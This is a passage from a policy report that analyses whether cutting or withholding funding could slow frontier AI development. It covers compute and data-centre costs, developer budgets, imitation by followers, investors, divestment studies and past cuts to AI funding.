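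A small funding cut does less to slow AI development when chips are scarce. Suppose factories can package a million chips a year and developers want to buy 1.4 million. If some investors refuse to pay and orders fall by 300,000, the factories still sell all million chips, and the remaining developers wait less. Output falls only if orders drop below a million. Over several years the cut would matter more, because chipmakers who expect fewer orders build fewer new factories. But in August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

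### Buildings and electricity

Companies around the world invested $565 billion in data centres in 2025, and the IEA expects another $4 trillion of related investment by 2030, including chips and energy equipment. The 93 AI-specific sites it is tracking grew from under 2 gigawatts of capacity to 17 in two years and should reach about 50 when construction finishes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

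The cost per gigawatt depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion for each gigawatt that reaches the servers, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The cost is nearer $30 billion per gigawatt when counting all the power a site can draw, including power for cooling. At that rate, completing the remaining 33 gigawatts at the IEA's 93 sites would cost roughly $1 trillion.

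Some of the scarcest equipment in a data center makes up a small part of its cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on research by the investment firm Bernstein, puts transformers at about 5% of the total and generators and turbines at about 6%. But a developer who cannot get transformers may have to leave a building full of chips switched off.

Electricity is also cheap compared with chips, and developers have more trouble getting connected to the grid than paying for power. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies plan far more data-centre capacity than the grids can currently supply, and the IEA doubts that they will build all of it. New transmission lines can take several times as long to build as a data centre. Some companies have put jet engines on their sites to generate power, but turbine blades are scarce too. For now, a legislature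 could probably slow a particular data centre more by refusing it a grid connection than by ending a modest tax break.

### Staff, data and experiments

AI companies spend most of their money on compute, even though the field is known for high salaries. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from compute. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, staff accounted for about 15% and 23% of spending.

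The cost of data is harder to find, because the companies do not report it separately. A developer may buy text from publishers, pay specialists to write difficult problems, or have existing models generate examples. The last method uses compute, so it appears in the accounts as research spending. If MiniMax and Z.ai recorded the data they bought under "other" costs, it was at most about 27% of MiniMax's spending and 15% of Z.ai's. It could have been much less, since that category covers everything except staff and compute.

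When people discuss the price of a model, they usually mean the cost of the final training run, which produces the model customers use. Before that run begins, researchers have to find out what works, so they test ideas on small models, generate data and train some models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of three companies' final runs with their total spending on compute for research and development.

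| Company and period | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models, and falls to about 12% without those models. Still, all three companies spent most of their research compute on work other than the final runs.

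The final training runs have become far more expensive too. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of energy and hardware wear during a run had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. They forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. More recent data suggest slightly slower growth. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's figures to July 2026 and puts the costliest run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023, or about a doubling each year.

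Developers have built larger models mostly by spending more. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of this growth to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

### What a leading laboratory spends

The best public evidence about a frontier developer's costs comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares. Anthropic does not say how it divides compute between training and free users, so Tom's Hardware estimated two of the figures below. The sales figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

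| Anthropic's spending, January to June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute for training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion |
| Compute for paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Compute for free users | At most $640 million |
| Sales, marketing and fees to partners | $3.2 billion |

Training, research and internal use took about two thirds of the $8.95 billion compute bill. If Anthropic only wanted to keep selling its existing models, it could avoid much of this cost. It would probably lose customers to rivals with better models, but it could keep operating the machines it had.

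OpenAI is also expensive to run. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, relies on leaked accounts and puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion. Nearly half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

Anthropic has committed to spending much more in future. Tom's Hardware adds up the deals in the filing to roughly $800 billion by 2036 and estimates that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic says it buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its current chips largely result from earlier decisions.

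### One budget from start to finish

Suppose a new developer wants to own one data centre with a gigawatt of power for its servers, and to employ 1,000 researchers and engineers. Epoch AI models a typical American site of this size, with racks that each hold 72 Nvidia chips.

1. **Chips.** A rack draws about 120 kilowatts. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, enough for about 8,300 racks, or 600,000 chips.
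2. **Price.** ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the cost of nearly 2,200 racks at just over $5.6 billion, or about $2.55 million each. The developer therefore pays about $21 billion for racks, which is around $35,000 per chip.
3. **Network.** The racks have to exchange data constantly during training. Epoch AI's figures imply that the cables and switches between them cost about $3 billion.
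4. **Building.** The shell, cooling, transformers and other facilities add about $14 billion.
5. **Electricity.** On average the servers use 71% of their maximum power, and cooling and other overheads add 14% to that. The site therefore draws about 809,000 kilowatts. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, this costs about $590 million.
6. **Other running costs.** Maintenance, taxes, water and the site's own workers cost roughly $300 million a year.
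7. **Researchers.** If each costs $1 million a year including shares, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the total is $1 billion.

| Item | Cost to build | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | $21 billion | |
| Network | $3 billion | |
| Building and power equipment | $14 billion | |
| Electricity | | $0.6 billion |
| Other running costs | | $0.3 billion |
| Researchers and engineers | | $1.0 billion |
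| **Total** | **$38 billion** | **$1.9 billion** |

The developer needs about $40 billion by the end of its first year of operation. It could instead rent the whole site, but the owner would want to recover the cost of construction with interest. Epoch AI estimates that renting would cost $8.5 billion a year, and the researchers would bring the project's total to about $9.5 billion. The site would cost about $13 billion a year if the chips remained useful for three years and $7 billion if they remained useful for seven.

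Electricity makes up only about 6% of this yearly bill. If its price doubled, the developer would pay about $600 million more, which is unlikely to end a project of this size. Cutting the developer's chip budget by a third would leave it with 200,000 fewer chips.

The trillion-parameter training run in the introductory example took a hundred thousand chips about five weeks. At the same speed per chip, this data centre could finish the same run in less than six days. Six days' use of the site costs about $140 million, or 1.6% of its yearly cost. The developer would use the rest of the year to run experiments, train larger models and serve customers.

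A budget of $9.5 billion a year is also small by the leaders' standards. Anthropic's five largest contracts would cost roughly eleven times as much per year. A developer with this budget could probably train an impressive model, but it would struggle to stay at the frontier for long against competitors who could try many more ideas.

### Why the second copy is cheaper

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report that put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million. The company calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said the figure covered only V3's official training, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips. Many people still took it as proof that frontier AI had become cheap.

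If DeepSeek devoted the same share of its research compute to final runs as the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, it would have spent about $25 million to $58 million on research compute in total. This is a rough guess, because DeepSeek may have worked quite differently. The total would still be a tiny fraction of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in the same year, though OpenAI was paying for many projects rather than one model.

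Algorithmic progress is one reason why later developers can pay less. The term refers to improvements in methods that give the same capability for less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months. The uncertainty was large, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. (Two of Mechanize's founders, Besiroglu and Erdil, were among the authors.)

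Suppose the first run to reach some capability cost $400 million. If chip prices stayed the same, the cost of repeating it would fall as follows.

| Time since the first run | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $76 million | $141 million | $221 million |
| 2 years | $14 million | $50 million | $122 million |
| 5 years | $100,000 | $2.2 million | $21 million |

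The five-year figures extrapolate the estimate a long way and are too unreliable for planning. The underlying study measured text prediction, but autonomous machines also depend on later trial-and-error training, where the rate may differ. Even at the slowest rate, though, the cost falls by more than two thirds in two years. A lack of money might keep a small group from reproducing a frontier model for a few years, but it would be a poor way to prevent it permanently.

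The cost of the frontier is rising despite this decline. Better methods make an old capability cheaper, but developers spend the savings, and much more, on reaching a new one.

A follower can also avoid some of the leader's mistakes, and Denain and Wu describe several ways to do so. It can read published research, hear rumours about what worked, or study how a leading model behaves. It can also train its own model on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Even knowing that something is possible helps, since researchers can then stop looking elsewhere.

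If followers save a lot on experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research spending. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, so the evidence from these companies is inconclusive. The argument is still plausible, and it weakens cheap imitation as a reason not to cut funding, because followers get much of their knowledge from experiments that the leaders paid for. If the leaders could no longer pay, followers would have to do more of the expensive exploration themselves, which would make the next advance more expensive for them too.

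### How far behind the followers are

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts how many days earlier a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

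Other measurements give different results. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trail by an average of three months on its general index of capability, but by six to seven months at hacking and other cybersecurity tasks. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests probably better predict how it will handle unfamiliar work. Three months is a reasonable estimate for many tasks, but too low for some that matter to safety.

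The gap may also be growing. The US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and leading American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it could not get enough chips, and that the gap could reach nine months. If so, withholding what followers need can slow them too.

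A model with a short lag may still have been expensive to build. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, and neither its lag nor Kimi's shows how much the developers spent. The measurements are better evidence about access to models. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, people who could never have paid to train it can get it for free.

### Which projects a lack of money could stop

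Running a released model takes far less money than training one. A model with a trillion parameters occupies 500 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, as is common. It would fit on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which ChinaTalk prices at about $450,000. At the electricity price in the budget above, the server's power would cost at most about $7,500 a year, before cooling. Renting eight chips instead would cost $105,000 to $210,000 a year, at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip.

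A company or a criminal group could afford this, and adding ordinary software that lets the model open files and run programs would give them an autonomous machine. It might work less well than the best closed systems, and one server could handle only a limited number of tasks at once. But funders have little influence over someone who needs only a few hundred thousand dollars, and they could not easily recall the models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had passed a billion downloads by March 2026, according to the newsletter Technically. Many of those must have been repeat or automatic downloads, but a great many people clearly have copies.

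| Project | Rough cost | Could a lack of money stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the frontier | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Yes, if the cut were deep and nobody replaced the money |
| Copying it months or years later | Tens of millions to billions of dollars, depending on the delay | It could stop small groups for a time, but not rich companies or large states |
| Running a released model | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | No |

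The work therefore needs very large sums at the frontier, but not with the machines people already have. Copying is a mixed case. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $312 million in six months. Few start-ups could raise this much after a broad loss of confidence in AI, but the sum is modest for a government or a large technology company.

Anyone who wants to prevent machines more dangerous than today's has a reason to focus on spending on frontier AI, which involves the largest sums and the fewest developers. Someone who objects to any autonomous machine would need another method, such as a law against using them for certain kinds of work.

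Even a deep cut in new spending would leave a very large number of chips in place. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped by the end of 2027 could simultaneously support between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open models. If a developer went bankrupt, its lenders would have little reason to scrap its equipment. The data centre in the budget above cost $38 billion to build but only about $0.9 billion a year to run, so a new owner could rent it out profitably for far less than the original owner needed to charge.

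## Who supplies the money, and could they be made to stop

Much of the money for frontier AI passes through five American companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they own very large cloud data centres, which they use themselves and rent to developers such as Anthropic. Their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, known as capital expenditure, doubled to $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*).

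A company that builds with its own earnings does not need an investor's consent. The five companies generated a record $542.9 billion in cash from their businesses over those nine months, but that was $14 billion less than their capital expenditure, the first such shortfall in figures going back to 2011. They also paid their shareholders $50.6 billion, so they had to find about $65 billion from reserves, borrowing or share sales.

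That gives outside funders only a little influence. The $65 billion was about 12% of capital expenditure, and the companies could have closed most of the gap by suspending payments to shareholders. Some companies depend on outside money much more than others. In the third quarter, Amazon spent $75.9 billion on capital projects while its operations generated $42.4 billion, and it raised $48.1 billion in long-term debt. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left after its capital spending.

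### Lenders, shareholders and venture funds

Hyperscalers borrow mainly by selling bonds, which are tradable loans, to insurers, pension funds and other investors. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to exceed $305 billion in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Worldwide, AI-related borrowing of all kinds had reached about $450 billion by early September, more than double the total for 2025.

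Some developers and data-centre builders borrow from private credit funds, which lend their clients' money directly. ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that such funds will finance about $700 billion of data-centre spending between 2026 and 2028.

Companies can also sell new shares. Anthropic's November offering raised $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion that went to its founders, who sold their own shares. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD took part in a separate private sale worth $26 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised about $75 billion in June.

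Before a company sells shares to the public, it usually raises money from venture capital funds and other private investors. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), citing data from the research firm CB Insights, reports that AI companies raised $495.5 billion this way in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together 46% of the total.

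Most of this money goes to a few companies, but it does not necessarily come from a few investors. American venture deals were worth $320 billion in 2025, yet traditional venture funds in the country raised only $67 billion from their own clients that year, according to their trade association, the NVCA (2026). Hedge funds, large companies, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds (which invest a state's money) took part in deals that made up 83% of the total value. The association conservatively estimates that these investors contributed $80 billion to $100 billion or more of their own.

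The sovereign funds GIC of Singapore and the Qatar Investment Authority joined a $13 billion investment in Anthropic in September 2025. Dario Amodei had earlier worried about taking money from authoritarian countries. Euro2day's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that he wrote in a memo to staff that a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. This suggests that a boycott might not leave developers short of cash. Even a developer with scruples about its funders relaxed them when it wanted more money, and one facing a boycott would have a stronger reason to do so.

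### Counting each dollar once

Adding these figures would count some of the money several times. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). A dollar from Microsoft could therefore count as an investment in Anthropic, as revenue when Anthropic rents Microsoft's chips, and as capital expenditure when Microsoft builds more capacity.

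The amounts raised through bonds also overlap with other figures. A company may use the money to repay old debts, build up reserves or buy a stake in a developer. The $305 billion therefore shouldn't be added to the hyperscalers' $556.9 billion, much of which came from their own businesses.

The two streams together came to somewhere between roughly $557 billion and $1.05 trillion in the first nine months of 2026. The total would be at the low end if AI companies passed all their venture money to the five hyperscalers, which spent it all on data centres, and at the high end if none of the money overlapped. This range leaves out Chinese technology companies and the data centres that smaller firms build with borrowed money.

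Customers also supply money. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and its profit was $1.6 billion by an adjusted measure that leaves out some costs, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A boycott by investors would not cut off this money. But Anthropic has committed to spending far more than this on computing, so it needs investors or many more customers to keep growing as planned.

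### Public money and local permission

Public budgets for AI are small compared with these sums, at least in the United States. US civilian agencies were spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s, and the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, much of it for drones. Together these amount to about 2% of the $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta may invest in 2026. Congress also set aside $39 billion in 2022 to subsidise chip factories, but that money covers several years and many kinds of chips.

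China's government has more direct influence over where money goes. In 2024 it set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors. The European Commission said in February 2025 that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, but only €50 billion was to be public money. The rest was private pledges, which belong in the private total.

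American states also help pay for data centres by exempting the equipment from sales tax. Virginia's legislative auditors put the cost of its exemption at $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. For the data centre described earlier, with $24 billion of racks and network equipment, an exemption from a 6% tax would be worth $1.4 billion, or nearly 4% of the cost of building it. A developer could build in another state if only one ended its exemption. Ending the exemption in every state would raise the developer's costs by about 4%, which might lead it to build slightly less.

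Refusing permission to build data centres differs from withholding money because the developer keeps its cash. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that states and municipalities are increasingly blocking data centres. A developer blocked in one county can look for another site, though it may lose a year or more in the search. Campaigners may find blocking construction easier than cutting off funding because local officials can act without persuading investors, but success there doesn't show whether funders would withhold money.

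### Persuading funders or binding them

| Source of money | Who decides | How they could refuse | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash | Boards and controlling shareholders | Cut capital expenditure | Fear of falling behind rivals |
| Bonds | Insurers, pension funds, bond funds | Decline new bonds | Many other possible buyers |
| Private credit | Credit funds and their clients | Refuse loans or charge more | Guarantees from richer companies |
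| Share offerings | Fund managers, individual investors | Stay out of the sale | Strong demand from others |
| Venture capital | Venture funds and their clients | Skip the next round | Large companies can replace them |
| Sovereign funds | The governments that own them | Order the fund not to invest | National ambitions in AI |
| Public budgets and tax breaks | Legislatures | Cut or attach conditions | Competition between places |

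A few boards control a large part of the spending, which supports the premise that funders are few, but it is less clear that anyone can persuade them. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, so he can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Many ordinary savers own shares in AI companies through funds that copy a share index. If Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100, for instance, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares whatever their clients think of the company.

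Governments could restrict private funding of AI without spending anything. A legislature could forbid public pension funds from buying newly issued AI shares, and a financial regulator could make banks hold more capital against loans for data centres, which would make those loans more expensive. The American and British governments have shown little interest in such measures. On the day it warned about AI borrowing, the Bank of England proposed reducing British lenders' capital requirements, which would free up around £100 billion for lending of all kinds, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

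### What happens when ethical investors sell

Divestment has to work through the share price, because it takes no cash from a company directly. When sales push the price down, new buyers pay less for the same expected profits, so they expect a higher return. That return is the company's cost of capital, the rate a new project must earn to be worth funding. When the rate rises, some projects are no longer worth building.

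In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculated the size of this effect for ethical investing in the United States. Ethical investors held less than 2% of stock-market wealth and avoided about a quarter of companies. Divestment on this scale raised those companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 of a percentage point). A company raising $10 billion would have to earn an extra $440,000 a year.

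A simplified version of the calculation shows why the number is so small. Let *s* be the share of investors' wealth that refuses the targeted companies, *d* those companies' share of the market, and *E* the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the targeted shares and the rest, which is 1 if they always move together. If both groups of shares are equally volatile, then:

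rise in the cost of capital ≈ 2*d*(1 − *ρ*)*E* × *s*/(1 − *s*)

The remaining investors have to hold the shares that the others sold, and they want compensation only for the added risk. If targeted and untargeted shares move almost together, swapping one for the other adds very little risk. The results below assume that *d* is 25%, *E* is 6% and *ρ* is 0.93.

| Share of wealth that refuses | Rise in the cost of capital |
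|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 basis points |
| 20% | 5 basis points |
| 50% | 21 basis points |
| 80% | 84 basis points |

Berk and van Binsbergen similarly conclude that ethical investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Even raising the cost of capital by 84 basis points would stop only some projects. A company that expects a data centre to earn 14% a year will build it whether its capital costs 10% or 10.84%.

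They also checked the prediction against what happened when companies joined or left a leading ethical index. The companies' share prices and cost of capital barely changed. In Stanford GSB's interview *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk said that an earlier version of the model had given 0.35 basis points. With a trade group's much higher count of ethical investors, it gave only 8 basis points.

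A boycott of AI could have a larger effect than these figures suggest, because AI companies make up so much of the market and other shares are poorer substitutes for them. If they made up 40% of the market and the correlation were 0.7, a boycott by 20% of investors would raise their cost of capital by 36 basis points instead of 5. These inputs are invented, and persuading a fifth of all investors to take part would be very hard. Still, the 0.44 figure would need adjusting before it could be applied to AI.

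### South Africa

The best-known divestment campaign was against apartheid. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and C. Paul Wazzan tested its financial effect in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*. They used an event study, which compares a share price's movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the market as a whole. If the market falls by 1% and a share that normally moves with it falls by 3%, the announcement may explain the other 2 percentage points.

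TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008) reports that this part of the three economists' analysis covered ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986. They found that pressure from legislators and shareholders had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations. One reason was that these companies did very little of their business there. Nairobi Law Monthly's *Does Divestment Work* quotes another possible explanation, that the shares moved to "more indifferent investors and countries".

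The study is good evidence that the campaign did not make the companies much poorer. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a company with 1% of its business in South Africa could leave at little cost, while Anthropic has no business besides AI. Event studies can also miss an effect if investors expect the announcement and adjust the price beforehand.

Investors may have changed what managers did without changing the share price. *South African Disinvestment* found that firms in which institutions such as pension funds held many shares were more likely to join fair employment programmes for their black workers. These firms were also more likely to leave the country, which left those workers with a less progressive employer.

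### The case for stigma and refused loans

Some researchers think boycotts cost companies more than Berk and van Binsbergen estimate. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) describes a 2019 study of companies' scores for environmental, social and governance conduct. A one-standard-deviation drop in a company's score, roughly from the middle of the ranking to the bottom sixth, was associated with an extra return of 13 basis points a month, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. A difference of that size could change a company's plans.

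Higher returns might instead compensate shareholders for risks such as lawsuits. Luo and Balvers, in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, found that a premium for boycott risk remained after they accounted for litigation. But the premium also penalized companies that nobody had targeted. The size of the effect is unsettled. If the premium is real, it also rewards investors who ignore the boycott.

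Refusing to lend is more direct, because a borrower often needs new loans to repay old ones. In the summer of 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, the rand fell sharply, and the government suspended repayment of much of the country's foreign debt. The banks acted partly because unrest made the loans look risky, but activists had also been pressing them for years. A campaign may have the most influence on lenders who are already worried about losing money.

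Lenders have become somewhat more cautious about AI. The Bank of England observed that some private credit funds were choosing data-centre deals more carefully because they worried about the borrowers' quality. But Bloomberg reports that SpaceX had just borrowed $32 billion to obtain chips, and that Nvidia guarantees some obligations of other companies in the AI supply chain. A guarantee lets a lender who distrusts a small data-centre company rely on Nvidia's credit instead.

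Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that refusing new money works either, since plenty of other investors will fund a profitable project. Their argument is convincing for a $100 million factory but less so for companies that sell 8% of all highly rated corporate bonds, because many lenders limit how much they will lend to one borrower or industry. The Bank of England suspects that AI investment is helping to push up interest rates around the world. If so, the supply of willing lenders is limited, and each one that refuses makes borrowing a little more expensive for the industry.

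### How investors behaved in 2026

Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for slower AI development and won support from several rivals, unsettled investors. NDTV reports that it helped end a tentative recovery in an index of chipmakers' shares, leaving the index 19% below its June peak. Anthony Saglimbene, a strategist at the financial firm Ameriprise, said slower development would probably mean less capital spending and lower profits across the industry. But interest rates were also rising, so the essay may account for only a small part of the fall.

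This suggests that a credible promise to slow down could reduce funding even if no investor objected to AI on principle. Two months later, however, investors gave Anthropic more than $100 billion. They may have doubted that the company would slow down much, or expected it to do well anyway.

Professional investors were growing doubtful about AI spending. Between 6 and 12 November, Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers and other participants responsible for $461 billion. The share who thought companies were investing too much in AI exceeded the share who disagreed by a record 38 percentage points, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. Kommersant's *Bank of America* reports that 52% of participants expected at least one hyperscaler to cut its investment within six months, up from 30% in October. Only 16% wanted companies to invest more, while 42% wanted them to strengthen their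 finances and 33% wanted them to pay shareholders.

Anthropic priced its shares the following week at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had originally sought, though the valuation was well below the $2 trillion people had discussed some months earlier. Investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, so at face value about 85% of the orders could have been withdrawn without leaving any shares unsold. The real margin was probably smaller, because investors who expect to receive only part of an order often ask for more than they want.

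Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* reports that the shares closed their first day at $97.17. At that price, the shares Anthropic had sold were worth $13.6 billion more than the company had received for them. A modest boycott would have had to offset all this unmet demand before it cost Anthropic any money. Fund managers' doubts about AI spending in general evidently did not stop other investors, or perhaps the same managers, from wanting a stake in one of the most successful AI companies.

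### Whether a crash would do what a campaign could not

The Bank of England warned on 26 November that AI companies' share prices still looked "stretched" despite recent falls and depended heavily on future profits (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceeded $4 trillion. If one large borrower failed, lenders might refuse others, even financially healthy ones. Bernecker Börsenbriefe's *Bank of America* reports that 38% of surveyed fund managers saw hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely cause of a wider credit crisis.

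A crash could cut off money from funders whom no campaign would persuade. NDTV puts the expected capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at more than $1 trillion in 2027. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports that their businesses generated $498 billion in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate of about $664 billion. Unless those earnings grow, the four companies will need outside money or their own reserves to cover about a third of their planned spending. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports a forecast with the same proportion, in which they spend $1.8 trillion through 2028 and generate $1.2 trillion.

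If lenders and share buyers refused them any money, the four hyperscalers could still afford to invest about $660 billion a year, not far below their 2026 level, so the refusal would mostly prevent growth. Spending could fall much further if their boards also lost confidence, or if failing start-ups stopped renting their chips. A crash would therefore reduce spending most if it changed the boards' view of AI.

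Microsoft would be among the companies most likely to survive, since it still generates more cash than it spends. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would have to cut their plans, but their large advertising, shopping or cloud businesses would keep bringing in money. Nvidia was on course for a profit of about $239 billion in its current financial year and could support its customers for a time. But it earns that profit from the same customers, so its ability to help would shrink just as they needed it.

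Anthropic would enter a crash with about $105 billion of new money. That would cover roughly a year of payments on its five largest computing contracts once suppliers deliver all the capacity, and the company might have to renegotiate them. OpenAI raised more than Anthropic from private investors in 2026 but would have no money from a public share sale until at least 2027. The most exposed companies are probably those that borrowed to build data centres for a few developers, and start-ups that need another round of funding soon. Funding was already going to fewer companies before any crash. In the third quarter, about a third of the world's venture money went to 27 companies, according to National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026).

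A crash would also harm people who have nothing to do with AI. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports the Bank's July estimate that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce British output by up to 2.2 percentage points. AI investment probably accounted for about half of American economic growth over the year to September. An American government facing a recession might well become a substitute funder by lending to the industry or buying more of its services.

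A crash would keep investors away only until they expected profits again. In the same week as the gloomy survey, Morgan Stanley's strategists suggested that the AI spending boom could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk". A legislature that wanted a longer slowdown would have to restrict new spending while prices were low. The companies would have less money for lobbying then, but voters would be especially worried about jobs.

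## What happened when AI lost its funding before

Governments have cut funding for AI research several times since the 1960s. The officials responsible were disappointed by the results and did not see AI as dangerous, so they were not withholding money in the sense this report uses. The cuts are still a rough test of how much funding controls the pace of AI development, because we can see whether the researchers stopped, found another funder or changed subject.

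### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

From the mid-1950s the US military, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid researchers to write programs that would translate Russian scientific papers into English. Hutchins (2014), a historian of machine translation, writes that by 1964 these sponsors were worried about the lack of progress. They had asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC).

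*Language and Machines* (1966), the ALPAC committee's report, was harsh on machine translation. People who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. When human editors corrected the output, the Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the government's employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

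The committee estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer, because the committee's total included computer equipment and some unrelated research. He writes that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and that researchers long kept quiet about their interest in the subject.

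But much of the funding had ended before the report came out. Spending by the Air Force, the largest sponsor, fell from just over $2 million in 1964 to $680,000 in 1965, while the committee was still at work. Projects at three universities had ended by 1964, and Georgetown University, which ran one of the best-known projects, had received nothing since 1963. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978.

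The committee did not want to end research on language. Its chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the use of computers to study how language works. That was more than the government had been spending on machine translation. He made the recommendation because others at the Academy feared that funders who read only the report would cut funding for both fields.

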